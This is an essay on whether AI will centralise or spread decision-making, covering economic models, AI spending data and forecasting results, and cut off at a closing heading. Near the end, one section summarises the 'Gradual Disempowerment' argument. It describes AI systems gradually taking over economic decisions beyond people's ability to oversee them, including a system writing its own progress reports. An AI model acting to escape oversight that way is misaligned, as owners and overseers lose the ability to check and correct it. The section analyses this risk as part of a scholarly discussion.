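Some knowledge is hard to codify, such as the ability to read a customer's face, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan and senses that something is wrong, but couldn't list the cues. A bank could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but someone would first have to choose what to record, and the essay concludes that no system can fully escape human judgment. However, headquarters doesn't need to perceive what the manager does if it can predict repayment about as well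 as she can, and records of enough past loans may make that possible.

Rare cases are harder for AI because it has few records to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage there, as with unusual medical diagnoses, but expect it to shrink as AI learns from fewer examples. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answered this objection in slides for a workshop on transformative AI, saying that it "fights the premise of the workshop". That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't establish how soon real AI will satisfy the premise.

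Zou's main objection, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (2025), is that prediction is not discovery, because some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. But Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, insisted on it and overrode the rest of the company, so the example gives little reason to avoid deciding at the top of a firm, even though it is a good argument against deciding from existing data. Zou accepts that AI may improve planning inside firms, as long as they compete with one another in a real market.

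Communication delays keep some decisions local even if AI makes all of them. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act by itself. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which information about more of a network helps coordination but is older by the time it arrives. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a café chain but too long for a trading program. But software can make the decisions that delay keeps local, so local people needn't make any of them. Mission staff on Earth, for example, still choose where the rover should go.

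Laws and public preferences can keep local people involved where economics alone wouldn't. Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, licensing laws may continue to require a pilot in the cockpit or a physician at the clinic, and people may prefer a human judge to pass sentence. But laws are only as effective as their enforcement, and a law that requires a local signature doesn't ensure that the person signing made the decision.

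Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent times, which fits Hayek's view that economic problems arise only from change. They still expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. In the abstract of the published chapter, they write that AI "can shift" the best place for control, which is a little more cautious than "shifts" in the working paper's abstract.

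### Who decides at headquarters

In the model, K is the number of cafés that headquarters can process, whether its staff or its software does the work. Suppose a director can study two cafés in a morning, and AI then raises K to ten. Software now plans the baking for all ten cafés, but the director still has time to study only two. When ten managers each ran one café, the effective number of deciders was ten. That number falls to one if the director really decides all ten plans. But if she looks at only two, her authority over the other eight is mostly formal, like that of the manager who examines four proposals out of forty.

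*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) compares the costs of placing a person or an AI agent in each position of a hierarchy, but leaves open which of them holds authority there. Even the two plans that the director does examine may depend on the software. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how AI shapes what reaches decision-makers by sorting incoming cases and condensing long documents. If the software picks the two cafés and summarises their figures, it has already influenced what the director will notice.

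The director can still decide a great deal by setting the software's aims, as the bank's managers did when they put a cost on annoying a customer. At Mrs. Fields, people wrote the rules, so every store applied their judgment. But when a system learns its own rules from data, the director knows less about what she has approved.

To set good aims, people may need the local experience that centralisation removes. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the AI company Thinking Machines argues that people acquire the judgment to direct AI through continuous contact with the work. The company has an interest in this argument because its mission is to build AI that extends human judgment. Still, a director who has never run a café, and no longer hears from anyone who does, may not know which aims to set.

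One way to find out who decides would be to replace the director at headquarters with someone who has different priorities. If the baking plans then change in all ten cafés, the director decides, even without reading most of the plans. If the plans stay the same, the software or whoever configured it decides.

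## The view that AI spreads good judgment more widely

The third position accepts that AI makes knowledge easier to move, but expects much of it to move away from the centre. Goldfarb gives three reasons in his comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter. Headquarters' know-how may become available to local people, individuals may gain abilities that only large organisations used to have, and AI may spread quickly to almost everyone.

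### The franchisee who no longer needs the franchiser

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, café managers know things that headquarters doesn't. Goldfarb points out that in franchises it is often the franchiser who has the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market the product and run the supply chain, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI that captures this kind of knowledge would then help the franchisee more than the franchiser. A restaurant owner could forecast demand, plan stock and analyse customers as well as a large chain does, and might leave the franchise.

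In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this means more local autonomy. If AI raised α from 0.2 to 0.8, the coordination gain needed to guarantee that central ownership of two cafés is better would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Owners may also be able to coordinate without a headquarters. Goldfarb cites Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers who still make their own business decisions.

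But a franchisee pays for more than knowledge. Suppose a café owner pays $50,000 a year for advice worth $25,000 to her, a brand worth $40,000 and supply discounts worth $15,000. Leaving the chain would cost her a net $30,000 a year. If AI gives her equally good advice for $1,000, leaving would cost her only $6,000. She still stays, but she can now bargain for a lower fee or more say over her menu.

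Some owners may never need a chain or a large staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted a one-person billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat it as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation. Which one it is depends on what the company replaces. If it replaces a firm in which 20 managers made the decisions, one person now makes them. But if 20 such companies divide the market of a large company run by one director, 20 people decide instead of one.

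### Expert decisions for more workers

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could let more workers make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly trained experts.

Autor thinks computers made hierarchies steeper, although many people had expected them to flatten hierarchies by giving everyone information. In his view, information is only an input to decisions, so when it became easy to get, professionals' decisions became more valuable, while software took over the work of the clerks who had supported them. He expects AI to work differently because it can also supply some of the judgment, by guiding a worker through a case and warning of mistakes.

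Autor's main example comes from before modern AI. Nurse practitioners are American nurses with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped them make good decisions, but he gives most of the credit to institutions. The profession's founders had to set up training and certification and get the rules changed despite opposition from the American Medical Association.

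AI could therefore spread the ability to decide without spreading decision rights. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point in "The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind", using a model in which a better diagnosis is valuable only if the physician can act on it. If acting on it is worth $1,000, a clinician who can act in nine out of ten cases gains $900 on average, while one who can act in one out of ten gains $100. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that wider prescribing authority may be necessary to get the full benefit of AI diagnosis.

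In Autor's view, AI would let people who already have some relevant training make expert decisions, but it wouldn't turn untrained people into experts. He imagines replacing his own fuse box from an online video and finding that his box differs from the one shown. An electrician could adapt, but an amateur might start a fire.

Autor calls his thesis a claim about what is possible and "not a forecast". The thesis also assumes that AI will mainly advise people. Since he wrote, agents have begun to complete tasks that would take a person a week of work. An employer who can give a whole case to an agent has less reason to train a nurse or a paralegal to handle it, although physical work such as inserting a catheter still needs a person.

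### Who gains when ideas become cheap to carry out

Goldfarb expects spotting a business opportunity to matter more than having a large organisation to carry it out. Agrawal and colleagues' model shows who would gain from that change. Its full version adds differences in people's skill at carrying out ideas, and in the form that they use to study pay, the expected value of a person's work is

V = G × (B × s + θ/s)

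- G grows with the chance of spotting the next improvement. If later gains count as much as early ones, G is γ/(1−γ), as in the simple version of the model.
- s is skill at carrying out improvements.
- B combines the value of an improvement with payoff judgment.
- θ is the quality of the tool, and is zero for someone who works without one.

The tool's contribution, θ/s, is larger for less skilled people because the tool takes over work they did badly. But G multiplies the whole sum, so people who spot more improvements use the tool more often.

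In the invented figures below, skilled people gain $100 from each improvement, and less skilled people, with half the skill, gain $50. The tool adds $20 for skilled people and $40 for less skilled people. People with few ideas spot the next improvement half the time, and people with many ideas spot it nine times out of ten.

| Person | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, few ideas | $100 | $120 | $20 |
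| Less skilled, few ideas | $50 | $90 | $40 |
| Skilled, many ideas | $900 | $1,080 | $180 |
| Less skilled, many ideas | $450 | $810 | $360 |

People with many ideas and little skill gain the most. They once needed a department to carry out their ideas and could now start a business alone. The ratio between the highest and lowest values falls from 18 to 12, but the gap in dollars grows from $850 to $990.

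If people differ enough in skill relative to how much they differ in spotting opportunities, the dollar gaps shrink at first as the tool improves, then grow again once differences in spotting opportunities outweigh differences in skill. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies in which AI narrowed the gaps between workers may have covered only the early phase. The later phase would fit the superstar theory better, with the largest rewards going to the people with the best judgment.

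The model also gives a reason to expect that people will keep making decisions. A firm that automates a job completely has to fix the judgment in advance, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that fixed judgment misses some opportunities a person would notice. These losses compound. If a person spots the next improvement 90% of the time and the automated system 72% of the time, G falls from 9 to about 2.6. To match the person, the system would have to gain 3.5 times as much from each improvement. But this result assumes that automated judgment is never better than the person's. An automated agent that spotted 95% of improvements would have a G of 19, compared with the person's 9.

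### Competing suppliers and open-weight models

Goldfarb expects AI to spread as personal computers, the internet and mobile phones did, by becoming cheap. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and most consumer tools are still free or nearly free. More than half of businesses had a paid AI product or service by September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

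People could have wide access to AI and still depend on one supplier's terms. Goldfarb argues that competition limits the supplier's power, because a customer who can switch doesn't have to accept a higher price or an unwelcome rule. Open-weight models give users more independence because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer can't take it back.

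Competition between the leading AI suppliers is strong in late 2026. Stanford HAI describes their models as nearly indistinguishable. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that a third supplier, SpaceXAI, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. The average price of a million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, fell by 21% over the same month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported an earlier fall of 41% between March and September.

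Open-weight models have played a small part in this. In September, only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms that offer them, and some of those may have used only closed models there. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the platforms' customers were heavy users of AI. In June, their median spending per employee was 23 times that of the median business that paid for AI, and 96.4% of them also used OpenAI or Anthropic. So far, open-weight models have given heavy users more choice but have done little to make small firms less dependent on the leading suppliers.

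Goldfarb warns that wide access could also give more people tools for cyberattacks and advanced weapons. But if a supplier or government restricts the most capable models for this reason, fewer people can compete with those who have them.

### Access to one agent or a thousand

The main objection to the third position is that everyone may have AI but in very unequal amounts. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish availability (whether someone can use an agent), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents they can run). They expect most people to have basic agents, but access to remain unequal for the most valuable uses.

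The number of agents matters because a user can delegate to many at once. A café owner with one agent might test a single new menu while a chain with a thousand agents tests hundreds. Agents may also bargain directly with each other, so the owner's basic agent could face a supplier's much better one. But Sharp and colleagues note that extra copies of similar agents add less and less because their work overlaps, and that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one better agent. A cheap agent may also be good enough for many jobs.

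Spending on AI is very uneven. Among Ramp's customers in October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and firms in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, 625 times as much as the median firm. Kharazian also estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. If ten firms out of 1,000 did 80% of the buying, the effective number of buyers would be at most about 16.

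Ramp's biggest spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture funding. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader range of US executives and found a smaller gap. More than half of the firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800. The two sources give similar figures for the typical firm, since Ramp's $16.32 a month is $196 a year.

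Whether the gap between the heaviest business users of AI and typical firms is widening is less clear. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top 10% of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. Ramp's spending figures don't show the same trend. Median spending rose by about half between June and October, while the top 1%'s spending rose by about 28% between July and October. In *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, says that most firms caught up with the early users of the internet once the benefits were proven.

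Heavy use of AI may not bring much advantage either. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found no significant link between a firm's AI use and its revenue per employee. But the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI helped afterwards. They do suggest that heavy users weren't already earning more per employee than similar firms.

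Workers also differ in their access to AI, partly because employers decide who gets a subscription. In Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, 76% of employed users with an employer-provided subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free versions. Experience may widen the gap. Axios' *America's next class war* (2026) reports that people who had used Anthropic's Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, and that differences in task, country or model didn't explain this. But people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

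Some evidence also supports Autor's hope. AEI's *Who benefits from AI?* describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in which low-wage workers reported large productivity gains, often because AI let them take on tasks they couldn't do before. These are users' own estimates, and they don't show whether employers gave those workers more authority.

Few firms seem to run large numbers of agents without supervision. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The spending figures don't show whether a firm that spends $10,200 per employee on AI has hundreds of people directing agents or only one.

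### Holding a decision or renting it

A business owner who relies on another company's model and sales platform makes many decisions, but the suppliers set some of the conditions. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers because their rules determine which data and services an agent can use. A customer who uses a model over the internet may also have little control over when the supplier changes it. Running an open-weight model avoids this, but it requires computers and engineers, which large firms can afford more easily.

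A business can depend on a supplier and still make its own decisions, just as a café owner who rents her premises still chooses the menu. The supplier's power over those decisions depends on how much it would cost the business to leave. Suppose an online shop earns its owner $60,000 a year. Switching to another AI model would cost her $2,000 in the first year, while switching to another sales platform would cost $40,000 because she would lose her reviews and regular customers. If the AI supplier tried to control what she sold, she could leave at little cost. But the platform could impose rules, including rules about her products and prices, that cost her almost $40,000 before she left. Competition between AI models would protect her from the AI supplier but not from the platform.

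A supplier can also influence decisions without imposing any rules. If a thousand café owners ask the same model what to charge and accept its answers, those answers in effect determine their prices, although the owners keep the formal right to set them. A change to the model could then change prices in all thousand cafés at once. Owners would keep more of the decision, even with the same model, if they gave it different aims and rejected answers that didn't suit their customers.

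## The view that AI replaces human judgment and leaves owners in control

The first three positions all leave people making the important choices, whether they are a few exceptional directors, managers at headquarters or café owners with good advice. The fourth says this is temporary. It argues that people with good judgment are valuable now because AI can't yet supply enough good judgment. Once AI systems choose as well as the best people do, nobody will pay a premium for those people, and whoever owns the systems will have control.

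### How it differs from the superstar view

The two views can agree about the present. In the earlier example, a research director's 2% advantage was worth $200 million on a $10 billion programme, and a laboratory that can't get this judgment elsewhere may pay much of that sum for it.

Suppose a model then learns to choose projects equally well and costs $5 million a year to run. The laboratory no longer has a reason to pay the director more than about $5 million. If the programme grows to $100 billion, the director's advantage over other human candidates grows to $2 billion, but the model still costs $5 million, so the director's pay doesn't rise and the laboratory's owners keep the difference. Unlike the superstar view, the fourth position therefore requires only ownership, not good judgment, to stay scarce.

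Something similar happens to decision rights. A director whom nobody can replace can threaten to quit, so the owners have to let that person make some decisions. They can take those decisions back once a copy is available.

The owners needn't be good judges. Somebody still has to say what the work is for, as the bank's managers did when they put a price on annoying a customer. But an owner can set a broad aim, such as long-run profit, and let the AI work out what each project would contribute to it. Almost everyone has aims, so nobody is paid extra for having them, but ownership gives a person the right to have their aims carried out.

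### Pay when AI can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power that goes into the task, and α is the computing power needed to do one person's work. AGI makes α finite for every task, though it may still be very large.

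Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, when the amount of it stays fixed, either the economy eventually stops growing or the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and decision making. He calls the rest, such as crafts or hospitality, supplementary because the economy can grow while the amount of it stays fixed.

Human decision making can't stay scarce forever in this model. If people made all the decisions while AI did more and more of everything else, each decision would become more valuable, until it was worth more than the computing power needed to replicate it. Firms would then use AI to make it. AI ends up doing every type of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Restrepo suggests that judicial work may be supplementary, so people might still work as judges, but their pay couldn't exceed the cost of replacing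 them with AI.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + the sum of CEU × H over all skills)

Here Q is all the computing power in the economy, A is the output from one more unit of it, and H is the number of people with a given skill. CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replicate one of those people in the most demanding task they can do. Each person earns A × CEU, the value of the computing power their work saves.

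Suppose there are 100 workers, each with a CEU of 10, and a unit of computing power produces $20 an hour. Each worker earns $200 an hour, so together they earn $20,000 an hour. If the economy has 1,000 units of computing power, output is $40,000 an hour and the workers receive half. If computing power grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $2 million an hour. Each worker still earns $200 an hour, but the workers' share of output falls to 1%.

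Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not become poorer. Any representative group of them could set up an AGI-free zone and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market their total wages must be at least the value of that output. The argument can fail if the zone needs land or energy that AI firms want, although Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources.

Superstar salaries today are compatible with Restrepo's account of the long run, because the transition to this economy may look much like what the superstar view describes. A research director, for example, might read results, design experiments and choose projects. If progress in algorithms sets the pace, AI might take over the reading and design first, leaving the director to choose projects. That work could pay very well while only people can do it. When an algorithm takes it over, the premium vanishes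 and the director's pay drops at once to A × CEU. If a shortage of computing power sets the pace instead, pay moves gradually to the same level.

The two theories do conflict over whether quantity can replace quality. Rosen's theory assumes that it can't, whereas Restrepo assumes that AI can make up any deficit in quality through "the sheer application of compute". Applied to decisions, Restrepo's assumption would mean that a thousand runs of a mediocre model, or one very long run, could match the director's choice. That is plausible where someone can check the answers and keep the best, but much less so where nobody can tell which recommendation is right.

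How soon labour's share would fall depends partly on how much computing power AI needs to do people's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. On those figures, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. AI may need far less computing power than a brain for the same work, in which case labour's share would fall sooner.

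How fast equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ could also change the result. Albrecht (2026) raises both factors in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, which examines a similar prediction that labour's share of income will go to zero. If chips earn $100 in a year but lose $40 of their value, their owner is only $60 better off.

### Why the owners might be few

Restrepo's result concerns the owners of computing power as a group, and that group could be large. If every citizen owned an equal share of the data centres, incomes could be equal even if labour's share of income were zero. Restrepo mentions treating computing power as a public resource and distributing its returns broadly. The fourth position therefore needs a separate reason to expect ownership to concentrate.

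Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find that the costs of AI development favor large developers. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while running it for one more customer costs little, so a developer's average cost per customer falls as it gains customers. One model can also serve many industries, from programming to health advice, and the developer pays for most of its training only once.

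Rising training costs can reduce the number of developers a market supports. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $6 billion. The market can support ten developers. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for leading models had been roughly tripling each year. After two years at that rate, each developer would need $54 billion. If the amount customers pay above serving costs had grown fourfold by then, to $240 billion, the market would support only four developers. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

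They also describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner and so pulls further ahead. Evidence for the loop is mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

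So far no single developer has come to dominate the market for AI models. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. But competition between developers doesn't stop income from going to the owners of scarce computing power, and Korinek and Vipra found the chip market far more concentrated. They cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres.

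In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two scenarios. In one, AI is a cheap commodity that start-ups and small businesses can use as well as anyone. In the other, a few firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners. He didn't predict which would happen.

### More equal wages, less equal incomes

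*AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) argues that when AI does a task that a worker used to do, some of the income from it moves from wages to capital, even if the remaining wages become more equal. Evidence that AI helps weaker workers catch up therefore does not necessarily count against the fourth position.

The invented firm below shows how.

| | Before AI | After AI |
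|---|---|---|
| Novice's pay | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Veteran's pay | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Owner's profit | $100,000 | $192,000 |
| Veteran's pay relative to the novice's | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Owner's share of income | 50% | 64% |

Nobody in this firm earns less than before, and the relative pay gap has halved, but the owner has taken $92,000 of the $100,000 gain. Leigh cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Households with more capital benefit more, and the higher returns compound.

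Leigh also worries about who receives the profit. Factories bought their own electrical machinery, whereas many businesses now rent AI from a few outside companies, which could become "toll roads" across the economy. Part of the $192,000 in the table might then go to the AI supplier instead of the firm's owner. But suppliers can charge high prices only if businesses have no alternative, and competition was still pushing AI prices down in late 2026.

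In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on AI replacing anyone's judgment. He argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing, manufacturing and most other sectors. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory with the same amount of capital, so demand for labour falls. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and perhaps falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. He thinks the shift also strengthens what he calls oligarchy, because a small group owns much of the capital.

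Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that labour's share reached a new low in 2026. But if Krugman is right, an investment boom can lower that share while people still make all the important decisions, so the fall is poor evidence that AI is replacing human judgment. Krugman also says the share was already falling rapidly before the boom. In another essay, he is more sceptical of some extreme scenarios for capital and labour than he was a few months earlier. He has become more worried about the reward for traditionally valuable skills, which is closer to what the fourth position predicts.

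### Is AI taking over judgment?

AI has caught up with people most clearly in forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, after leads of about 11, 9 and 18 points in the previous three quarters, which showed no clear trend. By spring 2026, their lead had almost disappeared on the 99 questions both teams answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie.

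The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* points the same way but is weaker evidence. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how people would have done since. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus result avoids this problem because people and bots answered the same new questions.

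These contests test prediction. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and someone else had already decided it was worth asking. A research director also has to think of the ten projects and decide what success in each would be worth. Still, a director's reputation for judgment may rest largely on predicting which projects will work. If so, good AI forecasts could remove much of the premium, even if people still make the rest of the decision.

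Recent uses of AI in mathematics come closer to judgment, because finding a proof involves deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which settled a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the result.

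AI thus did the part of the work that would once have earned a researcher a reputation. But computer scientists already knew the problem was worth solving, and they could check whether the proof was correct. The research director may have neither advantage. AI also failed to design useful evaluations for METR, and much of that work is deciding what is worth measuring.

The strongest evidence that people still matter comes from ordinary work inside an AI company, where Google DeepMind's October report found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Elsewhere, Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that human review has become the next bottleneck after AI has written the code.

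The 88% figure covers several kinds of help. Steering a change may mean deciding what the software should do, while contributing to it may mean fixing a line. It also counts all changes equally, so the 12% that needed no human could be trivial or important. Still, the figure shows that a company with some of the best models hadn't automated most of its own programming decisions, let alone its choice of research.

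In Restrepo's model, people keep the last tasks until AI can do them too, so a high level of human involvement in one month can't refute the fourth position. It would be more informative to know whether that level falls with each generation of AI models, but there is no earlier figure to compare with October's. Even a stable human lead can disappear quickly. In the forecasting results, the professionals' lead lasted through four quarters of testing and then vanished within a year.

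### Owners who don't understand their systems

If AI does come to make most decisions, its owners may control it only in name. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy without any AI system trying to seize power. A firm that has staff check every AI decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, so competition pushes firms to hand over more decisions to AI. The work then becomes too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to check its work.

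Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. An owner's wealth could keep rising even as the economy served human wishes less and less. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress.

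Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, yet lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old source of wealth doesn't guarantee control of the new one. It gives less support to the idea that ownership itself stops conferring power, because the entrepreneurs who gained power were owners too.

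Defenders of this view can reply that owners don't need to understand a system to control it. They can replace it, sell it or switch it off. Shareholders have long been able to dismiss the boards of companies whose products they couldn't design. If an investment fund earns 3% a year while similar funds earn 8%, its owner can change the fund's AI system without knowing what the old one did wrong.

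This works only if the owner can see the results. The fund's owner can compare its return every year, but the owner of a research programme may need ten years to learn that an AI system chose the wrong projects, and the same system may also write the progress reports. Owners also become less able to switch a system off as they come to rely on it, much as the online shop's owner would accept costly rules before giving up her sales platform.

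Competition further limits an owner's control. Suppose one of fifty rival retailers replaces its AI system with one that treats suppliers more generously. If this raises its costs, customers may go elsewhere, and the owner must reverse the change or lose the business. An owner without rivals could afford both the more generous system and people to check its decisions. The monopoly that Korinek and Vipra fear would therefore leave a few owners with real control, while fierce competition would divide ownership among more people who might each have little left to decide.

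## Whether AI helps the most or the least skilled

The superstar view implies that AI should add most to the output of people who are already skilled, while the spreading view implies that it should help weaker workers most. Experiments have found both results. One economic theory explains the conflict by AI's role, holding that AI favours the least knowledgeable people when it only advises and the most knowledgeable when it does the work itself.

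### Knowledge hierarchies

The theory builds on a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. In a knowledge hierarchy, workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to solvers, who know more. This saves the solvers time because they see only the problems workers couldn't solve. Alfred Sloan said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions" as head of General Motors.

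Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a two-level version of this model. Each person has knowledge z between 0 and 1, and each problem has a random difficulty on the same scale. People solve a problem if their knowledge is at least as great as its difficulty, so z is also the share of problems they can solve alone. A worker who gets stuck asks a solver. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

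n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose that h is 1/2, that workers can solve half of their problems, and that a solved problem is worth $100. One solver can then support four workers. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the team produces $360 on average. Working alone, the same five people would produce $290.

### AI as a co-worker and as an adviser

In the model, every AI agent has the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, while advisory AI can only be a solver. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can use, so some autonomous agents work alone. Renting one therefore costs what it would produce alone, which is $42.50 for an agent that solves 42.5% of problems. Spare advisory AI can't produce anything alone, so its advice is free.

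The effect also depends on how many problems the AI can solve. Basic AI can solve as many as someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced AI can solve as many as someone who was a solver. The table shows pay calculated from the paper's equations and illustrative settings. In these settings, knowledge is spread evenly across people, h is 1/2, basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and advanced AI solves 85%. A solved problem is again worth $100.

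| Share of problems a person can solve alone | Before AI | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI | Basic advisory AI | Advanced advisory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 | $27 | $43 | $43 | $85 |
| Half | $62 | $50 | $64 | $63 | $85 |
| All | $158 | $200 | $200 | $156 | $124 |

An expert who can solve everything has time to answer two requests, and each answer is worth $100. Before AI, she supports about eight people who could each produce $76 alone. Other solvers compete for them, so she pays them $81 each and keeps $158. If she supports autonomous AI agents instead, each costs only what it would produce alone, so she keeps the full $200.

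Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable people because it takes away their best helpers. Before AI, someone who can't solve any problems works with a solver who can handle 76% of them. After AI arrives, the strongest solvers support AI agents instead, and that person is left with a solver who can handle only 53%. The new solver is cheaper, but the savings don't make up for the lost output.

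With advanced autonomous AI, agents can be the helpers. An agent solves 85% of the problems that the least knowledgeable person passes on. This takes half of the agent's time, which costs $42.50, so the person keeps $42.50 of the $85 earned. When the same AI can only advise, its time is free and the person keeps all $85. The expert's pay falls to $124 in that case, because she competes with free advice and has no agents to do routine work for her.

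People who know exactly as much as an autonomous agent always lose income. With basic AI, for example, the pay of someone who can solve 42.5% of problems falls from $58 to $42.50.

Pay and responsibility can move in different directions. With the same settings, 24% of people are solvers before AI. Basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and raises that share to 47%, while also widening the pay gap between top and bottom. Advanced autonomous AI takes over much of the solving and lowers the share to 15%.

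The experts gain only if requests for help do not take up too much of their time and AI leaves some problems unsolved. Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people lose if AI can solve everything, much as proponents of the fourth position expect. The model also takes the supply of projects as given, so it covers how people solve problems but not how a research director chooses among ten projects.

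### Experiments with AI advice

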